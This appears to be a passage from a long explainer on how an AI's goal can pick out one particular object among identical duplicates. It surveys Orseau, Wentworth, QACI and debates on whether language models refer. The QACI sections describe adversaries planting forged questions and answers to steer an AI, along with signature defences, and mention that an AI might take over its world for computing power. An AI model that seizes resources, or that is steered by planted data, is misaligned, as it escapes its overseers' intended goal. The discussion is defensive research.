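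Orseau (2014) asked a narrower question in *The Multi-Slot Framework*: which future observations should an agent regard as its own if someone can copy it? The formal work is in two papers in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014). In this framework, each agent occupies a numbered slot, like a robot body or a computer. At each step the agents act, the environment copies agents into other slots or deletes them, and every remaining agent receives an observation, from which it reads a reward. The agents can't see their slot numbers unless an observation reveals them.

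With a single agent, it is obvious which observations lie in its future. With copies, Orseau found no obviously right answer and listed many possible ones. An agent could count the rewards of its first copy only, or of every agent with the same memories, or even those in a slot whose number is the next prime at each step. The papers study these:

- A **copy-centred** agent counts the rewards of all its copies. Orseau divides the weight equally among them, because otherwise the total could become infinite if the copies multiplied fast enough.
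- A **static slot-centred** agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one particular slot, much as someone might care about the balance of a single bank account.
- A **dynamic slot-centred** agent counts only the rewards in whichever slot it is in now. If it doesn't know which slot that is, it weighs the possibilities by their probability.

Orseau tested copy-centred and slot-centred agents by offering them teleportation. In the simpler test, an agent can stay where it is for a reward *R*′ or let the environment move it to another slot for a reward *R*. A copy-centred agent that knows how the environment works goes wherever the reward is higher. A slot-centred agent never leaves as long as *R*′ is above zero, however large *R* is.

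In the other test, the environment puts a copy in the new slot and leaves the original behind. The copy gets *R*, and the original gets nothing and disappears one step later. The copy-centred agent gives each a weight of ½. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If the agent always accepts, its value *V* satisfies

*V* = ½(*R* + γ*V*) + ½ · 0, so *V* = *R* / (2 − γ)

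If it never accepts, its value is *R*′ / (1 − γ). It should therefore accept only if *R* is more than (2 − γ) / (1 − γ) times *R*′. That factor is 11 when γ = 0.9 and 101 when γ = 0.99. The agent expects half of its future to end with the doomed original, even though that original exists for only one step.

By contrast, AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent with unlimited computing power, accepts after enough experience whenever *R* is even slightly larger than *R*′, because every agent that remembers a past copying also remembers getting the reward. In Orseau's human version, someone duplicates you each night in your sleep, and one copy wakes in a blue room while the other is painlessly killed in a red one. After a thousand nights you remember only blue rooms, but it is hard to say whether that is a good reason to agree to the next night.

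### Copies of the agent and copies of the disc

None of these agents has a goal about one particular object, but the engineer can try to build such a goal from them. Suppose AI 1 is in the vault with disc A, and someone installs a copy of AI 1 in the warehouse with disc B. Each machine gets a reward of 1 at the end if the disc in front of it is intact. The agent that chooses a plan before the copying would score the outcomes as follows.

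| Outcome | Copy-centred | Slot-centred on the vault | Slot-centred on the vault, after a thief swaps the discs | Goal the engineer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A survives | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B survives | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither survives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy-centred agent cares about B as soon as it expects one of its copies to guard B. The only change is that someone has installed the program on another machine; the discs and the formula are untouched. The slot-centred agent gives the right scores while the discs stay put, but its goal is about the vault, so it has the same weakness as a goal about "the disc on the top shelf".

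The static version also depends on a name, because its formula contains a slot number. Orseau's framework numbers the slots from the start, just as labelled outcomes come with the names "A" and "B". The dynamic version replaces the number with the agent's own position, which makes its goal first-person.

Copying can still disturb a first-person goal. Suppose the environment copies AI 1 overnight from the vault with A into an identical vault with B. In the evening, the dynamic agent counts only what will happen in its own vault. In the morning, both machines have the same memories and see the same walls, so each assigns probability ½ to being in either vault. If they then have to choose which of two numbered doors to close, each weighs A and B equally. Orseau requires an agent to predict its own later behaviour correctly, so the evening agent must plan for A alone while knowing that its successors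 will weigh A and B equally. Painting a different number on the wall of each vault would prevent this, because the machine that woke beside A could tell where it was.

Orseau also describes an environment that copies every agent at every step, showing 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After *t* steps there are 2ᵗ agents, and every possible string of *t* observations belongs to exactly one of them. Specifying one agent therefore takes *t* bits, as many as there are in the string it has seen. Locating something in Hutter's endless row of numbers likewise takes an address as long as the thing itself.

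The copies in Orseau's papers cannot affect one another, because it was an open problem how such agents should predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the multi-agent case, using universes in which an agent's policy and its environment share part of their programs.

### Goals about every diamond

Many goals avoid the problem of duplicates because they don't concern any particular object. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, considers an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Two identical diamonds both count. The half-turn of the symmetrical universe takes each diamond to another one and leaves the total unchanged, so a name-free formula can express the goal.

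Giving an AI this goal is still hard, for reasons closer to de Blanc's problem. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Such an AI could find diamond in its models by looking for objects of type 6 (carbon) bound to exactly four others of type 6. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms. The AI's simplest explanation of quantum experiments would be a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, with unclear effects on ours.

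Even with a working translation, an AI that learns about neutrons would still have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but is heavier, counts as carbon. That decision is about which kinds of thing to value, whereas the engineer with two discs already knows which kind to value and has to choose between two objects of that kind.

If the AI is supposed to ask its programmers about such borderline cases, its objective must again refer to particular objects, because its programmers are particular people. Arbital suggests that an AI might identify them as the agents who caused its code, which raises the same difficulty as "the disc that caused this record". A commenter on the article thought the worry was overdone, arguing that whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again after a change in physics. This may well be right,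 and the AI would still identify the right programmers if the lessons still came through the same camera and microphone.

### Summing over everyone in the model

A goal can also include every individual of a certain kind and give weight to what each one wants. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) defines such a goal for cellular automata, which are simple model universes made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Nothing in a grid of cells is marked as a person, so Oesterheld includes every structure, meaning any finite set of cells and their states.

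How far a structure *str* at time *i* has the goal *u* is then a matter of probability. Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*u* | *str*, *i*) = *P*(*str*, *i* | *u*) · *P*(*u*) / *P*(*str*, *i*)

where *P*(*str*, *i* | *u*) is the probability that someone who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen that structure at that time. A structure that is unusually good at bringing about *u* therefore probably has *u* as its goal. Oesterheld hopes that rocks and random patches of cells will mostly get constant goals, which no outcome satisfies better than any other. The value of a whole history *h* is the sum, over all times, structures and goals, of *P*(*u* | *str*, *i*) · *u*(*h*). Nobody could calculate it even for a small automaton, as Oesterheld acknowledges.

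Oesterheld addresses duplicates in a footnote. The formalism includes the time *i* because identical structures at different times would otherwise have identical goals, and no structure could want something for itself without wanting it for all its duplicates in the same place. The cells already distinguish duplicates in different places, since a structure is defined on particular cells. The formalism therefore labels every place and moment from the start, and an individual's goal about itself can use these labels.

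Suppose the symmetrical universe is such an automaton, with AI 1 guarding A and AI 2 guarding B, and each machine's goal gets the same weight. The survival of either disc then adds the same amount to the sum, so the sum, like the earlier graded goal, gives no reason to save A first.

The weights might not be equal, though. For *P*(*u*), Oesterheld mentions a prior that makes a goal less probable the longer the program needed to state it. A goal about one disc has to include an address, and by Hutter's count an address among *N* places takes about log₂ *N* bits, which divides the prior probability by about *N*. The length of each address depends on how somebody numbered the cells, and if the address of A's cells is shorter than that of B's, the prior makes AI 1's goal more probable than AI 2's.

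## Pointing to one flower and locating one file, 2020 to 2023

A person could mark disc A once by hand and have a program track it from then on, rather than give it an address. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth (2020) asks how such a program could work, even in principle.

The problem starts with a simulation of a garden, detailed down to the molecules. A user draws a boundary around one flower at time zero. The code should then be able to list the particles in that flower at any later moment, or render a picture of it without the background. This is hard because the flower's molecules are replaced over time, the flower moves, blooms and wilts, and other flowers may look just like it. The code is allowed to return an error once the flower has rotted away.

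Wentworth rejects six easy definitions. The last column below applies each one to disc A and is not in the post.

| The flower is... | Why this fails | Applied to disc A |
|---|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at time zero | Most of them get replaced | Works fairly well, since plastic keeps its molecules |
| Whatever is inside the same boundary later | The flower may move | Fails if someone takes A off the shelf |
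| Whatever looks like the flower at time zero | It may bloom or wilt, and others may look the same | Also fits B |
| An instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers | Also fits B |
| The dense region connected with the original one through space and time | Someone may dunk the flower in water | Fails in the same way |
| Cells with the same DNA, and anything very close to them | A laboratory technique can swell the flower until its cells burst | Does not apply |

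The DNA definition would also fail for clones. One commenter thought that image recognition had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth replied that a network trained to recognise flowers can't tell two apart if they look alike. The commenter answered that commercial tracking systems use continuity of movement as well as appearance, so twins don't confuse them. This suggests that the code needs to use the flower's history as well as its looks.

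### A boundary that keeps the details in

Wentworth's own proposal divides the simulation's variables into three groups. *X* contains everything inside the boundary, *Y* everything far away, and *Z* the noisy region in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail in *X* before it reaches *Y*. Only a summary, *f*(*X*), gets through, and given that summary, the rest of *X* provides no further information about *Y*. For a flower, the summary includes its outer shape, which affects air currents and insects, but not the positions of its cells.

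The boundary extends through time as well as space, so it can move with the flower or stay behind. If it stays behind, the flower at time zero is inside the boundary, but the same flower an hour later is outside and counts as far away. The later flower's cells are still arranged much as they were at time zero, so the summary has to include that arrangement. A boundary that moves with the flower needs a far smaller summary.

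The same reasoning applies to disc A. Suppose A holds 40 billion bits, about as much as a DVD, of data that nobody has read, and someone carries it out of the vault. If the boundary moves with A, the summary needs little more than A's size, shape and weight, but if the boundary stays on the shelf, the summary needs all 40 billion bits, because they are also on the disc that is now outside.

The true boundary is therefore one for which the summary is locally minimal, meaning that slightly different boundaries would need larger summaries. A strange boundary, such as one that follows every particle that ever touched the flower, might need an even smaller summary. Wentworth excludes it by counting the complexity of the boundary as well:

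cost = size of *f*(*X*) + complexity of the boundary

Wentworth says that the idea can be formalised but has not been yet, and suggests testing it on a simulated wave. The particles that make up a wave keep changing as it moves through water, and simulating a wave takes much less compute than simulating a flower.

In a perfectly deterministic world, an observer who knows every molecule has no uncertainty left, so nothing inside the boundary can provide further information about anything outside. In that case Wentworth asks the summary to cover interventions, meaning changes that somebody might make. If someone flipped one bit on A at time zero, that bit on A would still be different an hour later, and a boundary left on the shelf would need a summary that predicts this.

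### Why the user has to draw the boundary

No term in the cost formula refers to a particular flower. Every flower, petal and cell in the garden has a boundary with a locally minimal cost. The user's drawing selects one of these boundaries, as a naming selects an object in Kripke's account, and the cost formula is then used to keep track of it.

The user's line needn't be exact. If it takes in a sliver of the shelf along with disc A, the code can find the nearest locally minimal boundary and select the disc. Some things have no such boundary. Wentworth gives as examples the north half of a flower and a particular cubic metre of air, which nobody would know how to find again five minutes later. A commenter pointed out that a flower minus one cell does have such a boundary, although people would never think of it as an object. Wentworth agreed, and said that anyone asked to track the flower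 minus that cell could do so. Choosing objects by their minimal boundaries resembles Lewis's preference for natural boundaries and has the same trouble with close rivals.

The proposal also partly answers the question of whether the engineer has named the disc or the plastic. Both have the same outline at time zero, but if A melts, it loses most of its internal structure. Wentworth would say that this destroys the object, so the boundary is around the disc.

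In the symmetrical universe, the half-turn maps every boundary around A to a boundary around B with exactly the same cost. The user can still choose A, but only from outside the simulation, by looking at a screen and storing the coordinates of the object on the left. An engineer inside the universe has no such screen and still needs some contact with A to single it out.

### Perfect copies, teleporters and rebuilt ships

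Wentworth considers other flowers that look the same and finds that they are "not a problem" because the method relies on low-level internal structure. Two ordinary flowers may look alike but have different veins. Discs A and B have the same structure throughout, and Wentworth doesn't work out how the method would handle such duplicates.

Suppose A's data consist of *n* random bits. The observer hasn't read them but knows that any copy has the same bits. The table shows how many of these bits the summary must contain, leaving out A's size and shape.

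| Boundary | No copy exists | B already exists outside the boundary | A machine copies A after time zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes with A | 0 | *n* | *n* |
| Stays on the shelf after A leaves | *n* | *n* | *n* |
| Goes with A and later takes in the copy | – | *n* | 0 |

If B already exists, A's data are useful for predicting B, which is far away. The summary then has to contain them wherever the boundary goes, so following A no longer saves anything. (An observer who did not know that the discs matched would treat them as unrelated, and the figures would be those for no copy.)

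Interventions would help distinguish A from B, because flipping a bit on A at time zero changes A later but not B. If the summary had to cover only the effects of interventions, the boundary that follows A would again need none of the data. But Wentworth would probably want the summary to cover ordinary prediction too, and then B is still a problem. Interventions also wouldn't help with a copy that a machine makes from A after time zero, because a bit flipped on A before the copying is different on both discs afterwards. The boundary that needs the least data then encloses both discs, as if they were one object in two places.

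A commenter asked whether a flower teleported as in *Star Trek* is the original or an identical copy. The commenter thought that this has no objectively correct answer and that the code should return "N/A". Wentworth replied that a method can be correct even when its answer isn't unique. If someone replaces a ship's planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old planks, the method finds several admissible boundaries, and people also recognise more than one reasonable way to say which ship is the original. A dividing bacterium is a similar case. But if someone rebuilds the ship perfectly, down to the molecule, all the information carries over, and Wentworth says the method would "unambiguously say it's the same ship".

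Suppose a thief scans A, melts it and builds a perfect replacement from fresh plastic. Under Wentworth's answer, the replacement is A, so an AI that used this method to keep track of the disc would not count the swap as a loss. An engineer who cares about the original disc would not want this result.

### A file in place of a flower

In 2023 the research group Orthogonal proposed to avoid pointing to physical objects. In a discussion with readers, its researchers argued that objects such as diamonds and strawberries are extremely complicated to point to in a way that still works if the physics changes. They thought that giving an AI the goal of making diamonds would be harder than alignment itself. They preferred to create a "statistically unique enough piece of data" and point to that, since pure information should depend less on what the world is made of.

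Their plan is called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023). Leake, who founded the group, also explained QACI in a dialogue among characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

In the plan, a computer generates a long random string of bits, called the question, and a person at the computer has perhaps a week to store another string, called the answer. Somebody starts the AI only after that. The AI's goal is a mathematical expression about what the person would have answered if the computer had contained a real request instead of the random string, such as a request for a good way to score actions. The answer to that request would be a mathematical function that gives every possible action a score, and the AI outputs one action that it predicts will score well.

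Nobody could calculate this expression exactly, because it involves simulating whole universes from their first moment. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* objects that there is too much chaos for such a simulation, however big one's brain. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Leake holds that the AI only has to make reasonable guesses about the result, much as we can guess what an acquaintance is thinking without simulating their brain. The critic suggests starting instead from a patch of spacetime that contains the AI and its user, but someone would then have to specify which patch, which is the same problem the engineer faced.

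The expression contains the question, *q*, and two more long strings called observations, μ₁ and μ₂, which may include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and a language model. It never mentions the person, the computer or the Earth, so any other information about where the person is has to come from finding these strings among all the universes that a computer could generate.

### How the location function works

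Leake and Persson call a stored string a "blob". Their location function takes a string *b* and assigns weights to possible ways of finding it. A world-state, ω, is the complete state of a universe at one moment, and a distribution δ gives each world-state a weight, which is generally higher for earlier ones. The function then works as follows:

1. **Take a pair of programs.** The program *f* splits a world-state into a string and a remainder, τ, which contains everything else. The program *g* combines a remainder with any string of the same length to make a world-state.
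2. **Test the pair.** If *g* inserts a different string, *f* must be able to extract that string again and find the same remainder.
3. **Favour simple pairs.** The shorter the programs, the more weight the pair gets. Information that both programs use counts only once.
4. **Choose a moment.** Among the world-states in which *f* finds *b*, keep only those with the highest weight in δ. These should be the earliest.
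5. **Favour fast programs and small changes.** The pair loses weight if the programs take long to run, or if the altered world-states have a different past from the original.

With *K* for simplicity, *R* for running time and *b*′ for a replacement string, each pair contributes

*K*(*f*, *g*) · δ(ω) · average over *b*′ of [ *SimilarPasts*(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)) / (*R*(*f*) + *R*(*g*)) ]

The preference for simple programs rules out a program that reads *n* arbitrary bits in the universe and flips those that differ from *b*. Such a program could pass the test in step 2 if its partner flipped the same bits back, but it would have to contain a list of which bits to flip. That list takes about *n* bits, whereas a program that reads *b* from its actual location needs only an address.

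A toy universe shows what the function does with a copy. Suppose the whole universe is a row of twelve cells:

0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0

The string 1011 occurs in cells 2 to 5 and in cells 8 to 11. One pair of programs reads and rewrites the first copy, and another pair does the same for the second. If the replacement is 0000, the first pair produces 000000010110 and the second produces 010110000000. Both pairs pass the test, so both get some weight.

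Their weights differ only because of the addresses. In binary, 2 is "10" and 8 is "1000", which is two bits longer. In the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit in a program divides its weight by four, so the first copy gets about sixteen times the weight of the second. If we number the cells from the right instead, the first copy is in cells 8 to 11 and the preference is reversed. If we join the ends of the row to make a ring, moving everything six cells along leaves it unchanged. The ring is a small version of the symmetrical universe, and no general fact about it favours either copy. Leake and Persson model each universe as the tape of a quantum computer, so their universes come with a numbering.

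### How rare a random string is

A random string of *n* bits appears by chance at a given place with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so among *N* places we should expect *N* · 2⁻ⁿ accidental copies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶. With one place for each atom, the expected number of accidental copies of a 300-bit string is about 2⁻³⁴, so the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 17 billion.

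The search also covers different programs for reading each place, and each program adds another chance of a match. There are fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than *L* bits. If *L* is 160,000, Hutter's rough guess for a program that simulates all known physics, the expected number of accidental copies of a million-bit string would still be below 2⁻⁸³⁹⁷³⁴. Leake imagines a string of several gigabytes, so accidental copies are hardly a danger in a universe of this size.

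Two independent random n-bit strings match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but a file and its backup almost always match. Leake and Persson's simplicity measure reflects this by treating a pair of identical strings as almost as simple as one string alone. A universe with a thousand copies of a file therefore has only slightly less weight than a universe with one. An ordinary computer may well have the same file in its memory, on its drive and in a backup.

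Even so, a random string can help the engineer. Suppose the engineer generates *q*, writes it on disc A, and gives the AI the goal "the disc that carried *q* at the start survives". A string of bits is a general description, like a pattern of scratches, so this goal is name-free. In case 1, where B is in a warehouse, the description fits only A.

On the duplicate Earth, the other engineer generates a string at the same moment and writes it on B. If both computers calculate their strings from the same starting number, both discs carry *q* and the description fits both. But if the computers use radioactive decay, and the decays are truly random, the strings will match only with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If they differ, each disc has a general property that the other lacks, and each engineer's formula contains the right string. The same would happen in the symmetrical universe.

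This works like the tag in the coin toss, except that the formula now contains what is written on the tag. Someone who found the formula with no other context could identify the disc it refers to without tracing any cables, provided nobody had copied the string.

The size of the universe also matters. In an infinite universe with enough variety, every finite string recurs somewhere. A related difficulty arises if every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch, as Leake and Persson expect. Our generator then produces *q* in a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the branches, but so does any alien generator that prints *n* random bits. This factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the result depends only on which generator is easier to find.

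### Copies that somebody makes on purpose

Leake distinguishes naive mislocations from adversarial ones. In a naive mislocation, the programs find a string in some random place where it means nothing. Leake hopes these errors will scatter, so the correct locations outweigh them in the average. In an adversarial mislocation, an alien civilisation or a later AI fills its surroundings with fake questions and answers to control what our AI does.

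An earlier version of the plan had no protection against this. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* explains that the search found question-answering users anywhere in the world, including the future, so a hostile intelligence could occupy most of the easily found locations. The suggested remedy was to favour users who come causally before the AI, because an AI can't plant anything in its own past.

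The 2023 mathematics uses the observations for this purpose. Somebody creates μ₁ before the question, and μ₂ after the question but before the AI starts. The formula locates the question in the future of μ₁, and requires μ₂ to be in the future of the question more than the question is in the future of μ₂. Leake calls this "a bit hacky". The formula then searches for the answer in the future of the altered question. It does not require the answer to come before μ₂, and relies on the preference for early world-states to exclude later forgeries.

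How much this preference helps depends on the starting point from which time is measured. In Leake and Persson's sketch, weight falls roughly with the square of the time elapsed. For an answer, time is measured from the question, so a forgery made ten weeks after the question has about a hundredth of the weight of a genuine answer given after one week, if both are equally easy to find. But for μ₁, time is measured from the beginning of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago, so a copy made a year late loses only about one part in seven billion of its weight.

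Step 4 of the location function is stricter because it discards all but the highest-weighted world-states, but it does this separately for each pair of programs. A pair that reads one particular drive will find the file there on Monday and ignore it on Tuesday. A copy on another drive has its own pair of programs, so it is unaffected.

A forger gains little by making many copies. Suppose the forger stores them in a numbered list. The address of copy number *i* takes about log₂ *i* bits, and each bit divides the weight by four, so that copy gets about 1/*i*² of the first copy's weight. All the copies together weigh less than twice as much as the first, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The forger would do better to make one copy that is extremely easy to find, for example by storing it at the start of a huge, otherwise empty memory.

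Leake and Persson also attach a signature to each answer. Without one, a short answer would turn up by accident in countless places. For an answer π to a question *q*′, the signed string is

*ExpensiveHash*(π followed by *q*′), followed by π

A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The signature has 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes, and Leake and Persson write that "this feels to me like it should be enough". Because the signature depends on the question, nobody can reuse the answer to one question for another.

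Unlike the keys that protect bank transfers, the signature is not secret, so anybody with enough computing power could produce it for any answer they liked. The hash therefore has to be one that people have the computing power to calculate but the AI does not. One suggestion is to use a hash that requires a quantum computer and give the AI only ordinary computers. The hash should also take longer to calculate than the time available to any correct extraction program. Otherwise a program could calculate the signature itself instead of finding it in the world. These measures would not stop a distant civilisation with its own quantum computers from producing the signature.

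Leake lists several unsolved problems, including whether aliens could use quantum branching to forge any string, and what happens if somebody launches a dangerous AI during the week when the person is answering. In *Orthogonal*, the group's founding announcement, Leake hoped to provide the research that other organisations were trying to gain time for. The published mathematics dates from 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone was still developing QACI in 2025 or 2026.

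### Weights instead of a referent

The location function never settles on one file. It spreads weight over many candidates, and the AI's goal combines the scoring functions that result from all of them. In the simplest version this is a weighted average:

*Score*(*a*) = *w*₁*S*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*S*₂(*a*) + …

where *a* is an action, *S*₁ is the scoring function that comes from the first candidate location, and *w*₁ is that location's weight. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective. If one file has nearly all the weight, the result is close to a goal that refers to that file. With copies, it may not be.

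**An earlier copy.** Suppose the engineer generated *q* last year for a test, and it is still on an old laptop in a cupboard. The search may find that copy as easily as the one on the desk. Putting a request on the old laptop would not lead to any answer, because nobody is reading it, but the formula could still count that location. For each question location, Leake and Persson scale the results up to a total of 1, so that a location isn't penalized for having a hard-to-find answer. As the formula stands, this would also scale up any faint accidental answers it can find for the old laptop that happen to make mathematical sense, so it would be wise to wipe the laptop.

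**A simulated copy.** Somebody may be running a detailed simulation of the Earth. The extraction program is then longer and slower, because it has to decode the simulation as well as the computer inside it. If the simulation is faithful, the simulated person gives the same answer as the real one, which does no harm. If whoever runs the simulation has tampered with the answer, the engineer has to hope this location has little weight.

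If the generator on the duplicate Earth has produced the same *q*, a copy of Wikipedia doesn't help tell the two locations apart, because the duplicate Earth has the same Wikipedia and all the strings occur there in the right order. The locations differ only in their addresses, and a few bits may determine which gets more weight.

The formula does at least match each question with its own answer. If *g* replaces the question on our Earth, only the engineer here sees the request, so only this engineer writes an answer signed for it. The engineer on the other Earth still has the random string. Like flipping a bit on disc A, this intervention makes the duplicates differ, but it doesn't determine which one to start with.

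QACI can tolerate this kind of duplication for its original purpose. The two engineers are in the same state and, barring chance events, would give the same answer to the same request, so it doesn't matter whose answer the AI uses, as long as the answer is about things in general, such as making people's lives better.

It would matter if the engineer's answer were "save the disc in my vault". QACI can express this because the formula passes the question's location to the answer, which can then define "the disc in the vault where this question was stored". The location plays the same role as the agent's position, *c*, in a first-person goal. But a first-person AI uses only its own position, whereas QACI averages over all the candidate locations. If the two Earths have equal weight, the four outcomes score 1, ½, ½ and 0, the same as if the engineer had asked for as many surviving discs as possible.

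AI 1 and AI 2 would then have the same goal, and AI 1 would have no reason to prefer the disc in front of it. This follows from the design. Leake explains that the AI is not told that its mathematics describes the world it is in, partly because an AI that cared about that world directly might take it over to get more computing power. The expression is meant to have the same value whoever evaluates it, so the word "my" can appear only inside an answer.

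## Whether the words of language models reach particular things, 2024 to 2026

QACI's designers avoided physical objects because they thought mathematics could hardly point to one. Most people today give an AI a task in ordinary language, by typing a sentence such as "Keep Alpha intact" to a language model, a program trained on a huge body of human writing to predict the next word. If Kripke is right about names, such a sentence might be enough to refer to one disc. "Alpha" stands for disc A because the engineer held A and named it, and anyone who picks up the name can use it for A even if they can't tell A from its duplicate, B. But it is disputed whether a language model can pick up a name in this way.

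### Luke and the ants

A model that has learned only from text has never seen a disc. It has learned the forms of words and the patterns they make, and form alone doesn't determine what a word stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this worry with the example of Luke, a student who has read one sentence about Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only real belief about the man fits Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same words, the marks would not refer to anyone.

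Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the name's history. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants don't. The texts a model learns from have the same history, whether or not the model has access to it, so the remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether language models belong to a speech community. Membership may require drawing ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are good at that. It may also require an intention to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think requiring an explicit intention is too strict, since children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether models have an implicit intention. Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation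 chamber since birth and has learned to converse through a screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

Unlike Peano, disc A is never mentioned in the training texts, where "alpha" usually stands for a Greek letter or a dominant wolf. The model gets "alpha" as a name for A from the engineer's message, so any chain from the name to A has to run through that message.

### Water, oxygen and the missing intention

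In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply, Ostertag uses the term "naive externalism" for the view that a word's history is enough to fix its reference. Ostertag points out that Kripke did not hold this view, because Kripke required each learner of a name to intend to keep its reference.

Ostertag also argues that history isn't enough to explain why a word refers to one thing and not another. Untreated syphilis can explain why John has paresis, one of its complications, and his friends don't, because only John had it. In the same way, history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because only H₂O has a place in the history of the word. But oxygen has a place in that history too, since it was there whenever H₂O was. One could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H₂O and not for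 pure oxygen. Yet chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Naive externalists would still have to explain how speakers defer to just the right uses, and they can't appeal to the beliefs and abilities that might explain it.

This objection matters little in the case of the discs. The history of "Alpha" includes A but not B, so it explains why the name refers to A rather than B. It can't explain why the name refers to A rather than to A's surface or data, which were also present at the naming, but the engineer can fix that by adding the word "disc".

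The missing intention is a more serious problem. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch grants that language models have no intentions as far as anyone knows, but argues that they don't need them. People are free to give a name a new bearer, so their intentions have to ensure that they keep the old one. A model's design ensures this instead, because developers build the model to go on using words as its training texts use them, and it can't decide otherwise. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this and holds that no chain connects a model's names with human ones, though the model's outputs can still have meaning derivatively.

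Koch's argument is harder to apply to a name given in a message. If a user types "from now on, Alpha is the other disc", the model will usually use the name that way. Koch could answer that the user has renamed the disc and the model has merely continued the user's practice. In that case, the name is only as stable as the practice of the people who write to the model.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw the opposite conclusion from models' lack of intentions. One of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." A person who says this has somebody in mind as the wearer. If a model without intentions produces the same words, they argue, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. The same would apply to "the disc is safe" from a model with two discs in view. But the engineer does have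 intentions, so even if they are right about models' outputs, "Keep Alpha intact" is still a meaningful sentence about A when the engineer types it.

### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in this debate and proposes a sixth. The positions differ on whether models grasp only the relations among words, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, or whether their words also refer to things, and on where any reference comes from. The last column below, which is not in Søgaard's paper, applies each position to the discs of case 2.

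| Position | Source of reference | Could it favour A over B? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have syntax only | None | No |
| 2. Models grasp relations among words, but their words don't refer | None | No |
| 3. A model's internal map matches the structure of the world | Structural similarity | No, because B's surroundings match A's |
| 4. Models take part in chains of communication | The history of the words | Yes |
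| 5. Only chatbots refer, because they learn from human feedback | Exchanges with people | Yes, if the exchanges concern A |
| 6. Søgaard's combination of positions 3 and 4 | Structure and history | Yes, through history |

There is evidence for position 3. The vectors that models use to represent words have such similar geometries in different languages that a program can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. But a matching structure can't distinguish duplicates, as the proof about automorphisms showed. Søgaard suggests that the internal map fixes the reference of colour words, while communication is the more natural source of reference for proper names.

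Søgaard argues against position 5 by imagining a model so good at conversation that fine-tuning it into a chatbot changes none of its parameters. The chatbot is identical to the original, yet under position 5 only the chatbot's words would refer. If people copied both files, and then copied the copies, whether a copy understood language would depend on which of the two files it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. Identical programs can differ in what they refer to, as AI 1 and AI 2 do with "Alpha", but those machines have had contact with different discs. Søgaard's two files differ only in that one went through a round of training that changed no parameters.

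Søgaard argues against relying on history alone by describing two models that learn from the same texts but start from different random parameters. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. Their histories are the same, but the first seems to understand more. Even if it does, the second model's word "door" may still refer to doors, just as Luke can refer to Peano despite his confusion.

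### A sentence about A and a goal about A

Suppose the engineer connects a language model to a robot arm in the vault, and someone secretly swaps the discs. The next morning, the screen shows "Alpha is safe" while the arm shields B from a leaking pipe. The sentence may well refer to A, because the engineer named A "Alpha", but it doesn't follow that the state that moves the arm is about A.

Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to a model's words and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Koch's argument also concerns the names in a model's texts. If these arguments succeed, they show that an output can refer to A, but not that the AI has a goal about A. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related point that a word's history doesn't explain how the vectors a model computes with can be about something outside language.

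One could look inside the model for a state that represents A and steers the model's behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions whether internal representations guide behaviour consistently enough across prompts to count as beliefs or desires. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state can represent the world without being a belief, because its function is to help predict text, and a false representation that does this well is not defective. That argument is weaker for a system also trained to complete tasks, because a false representation of the vault can make the arm miss.

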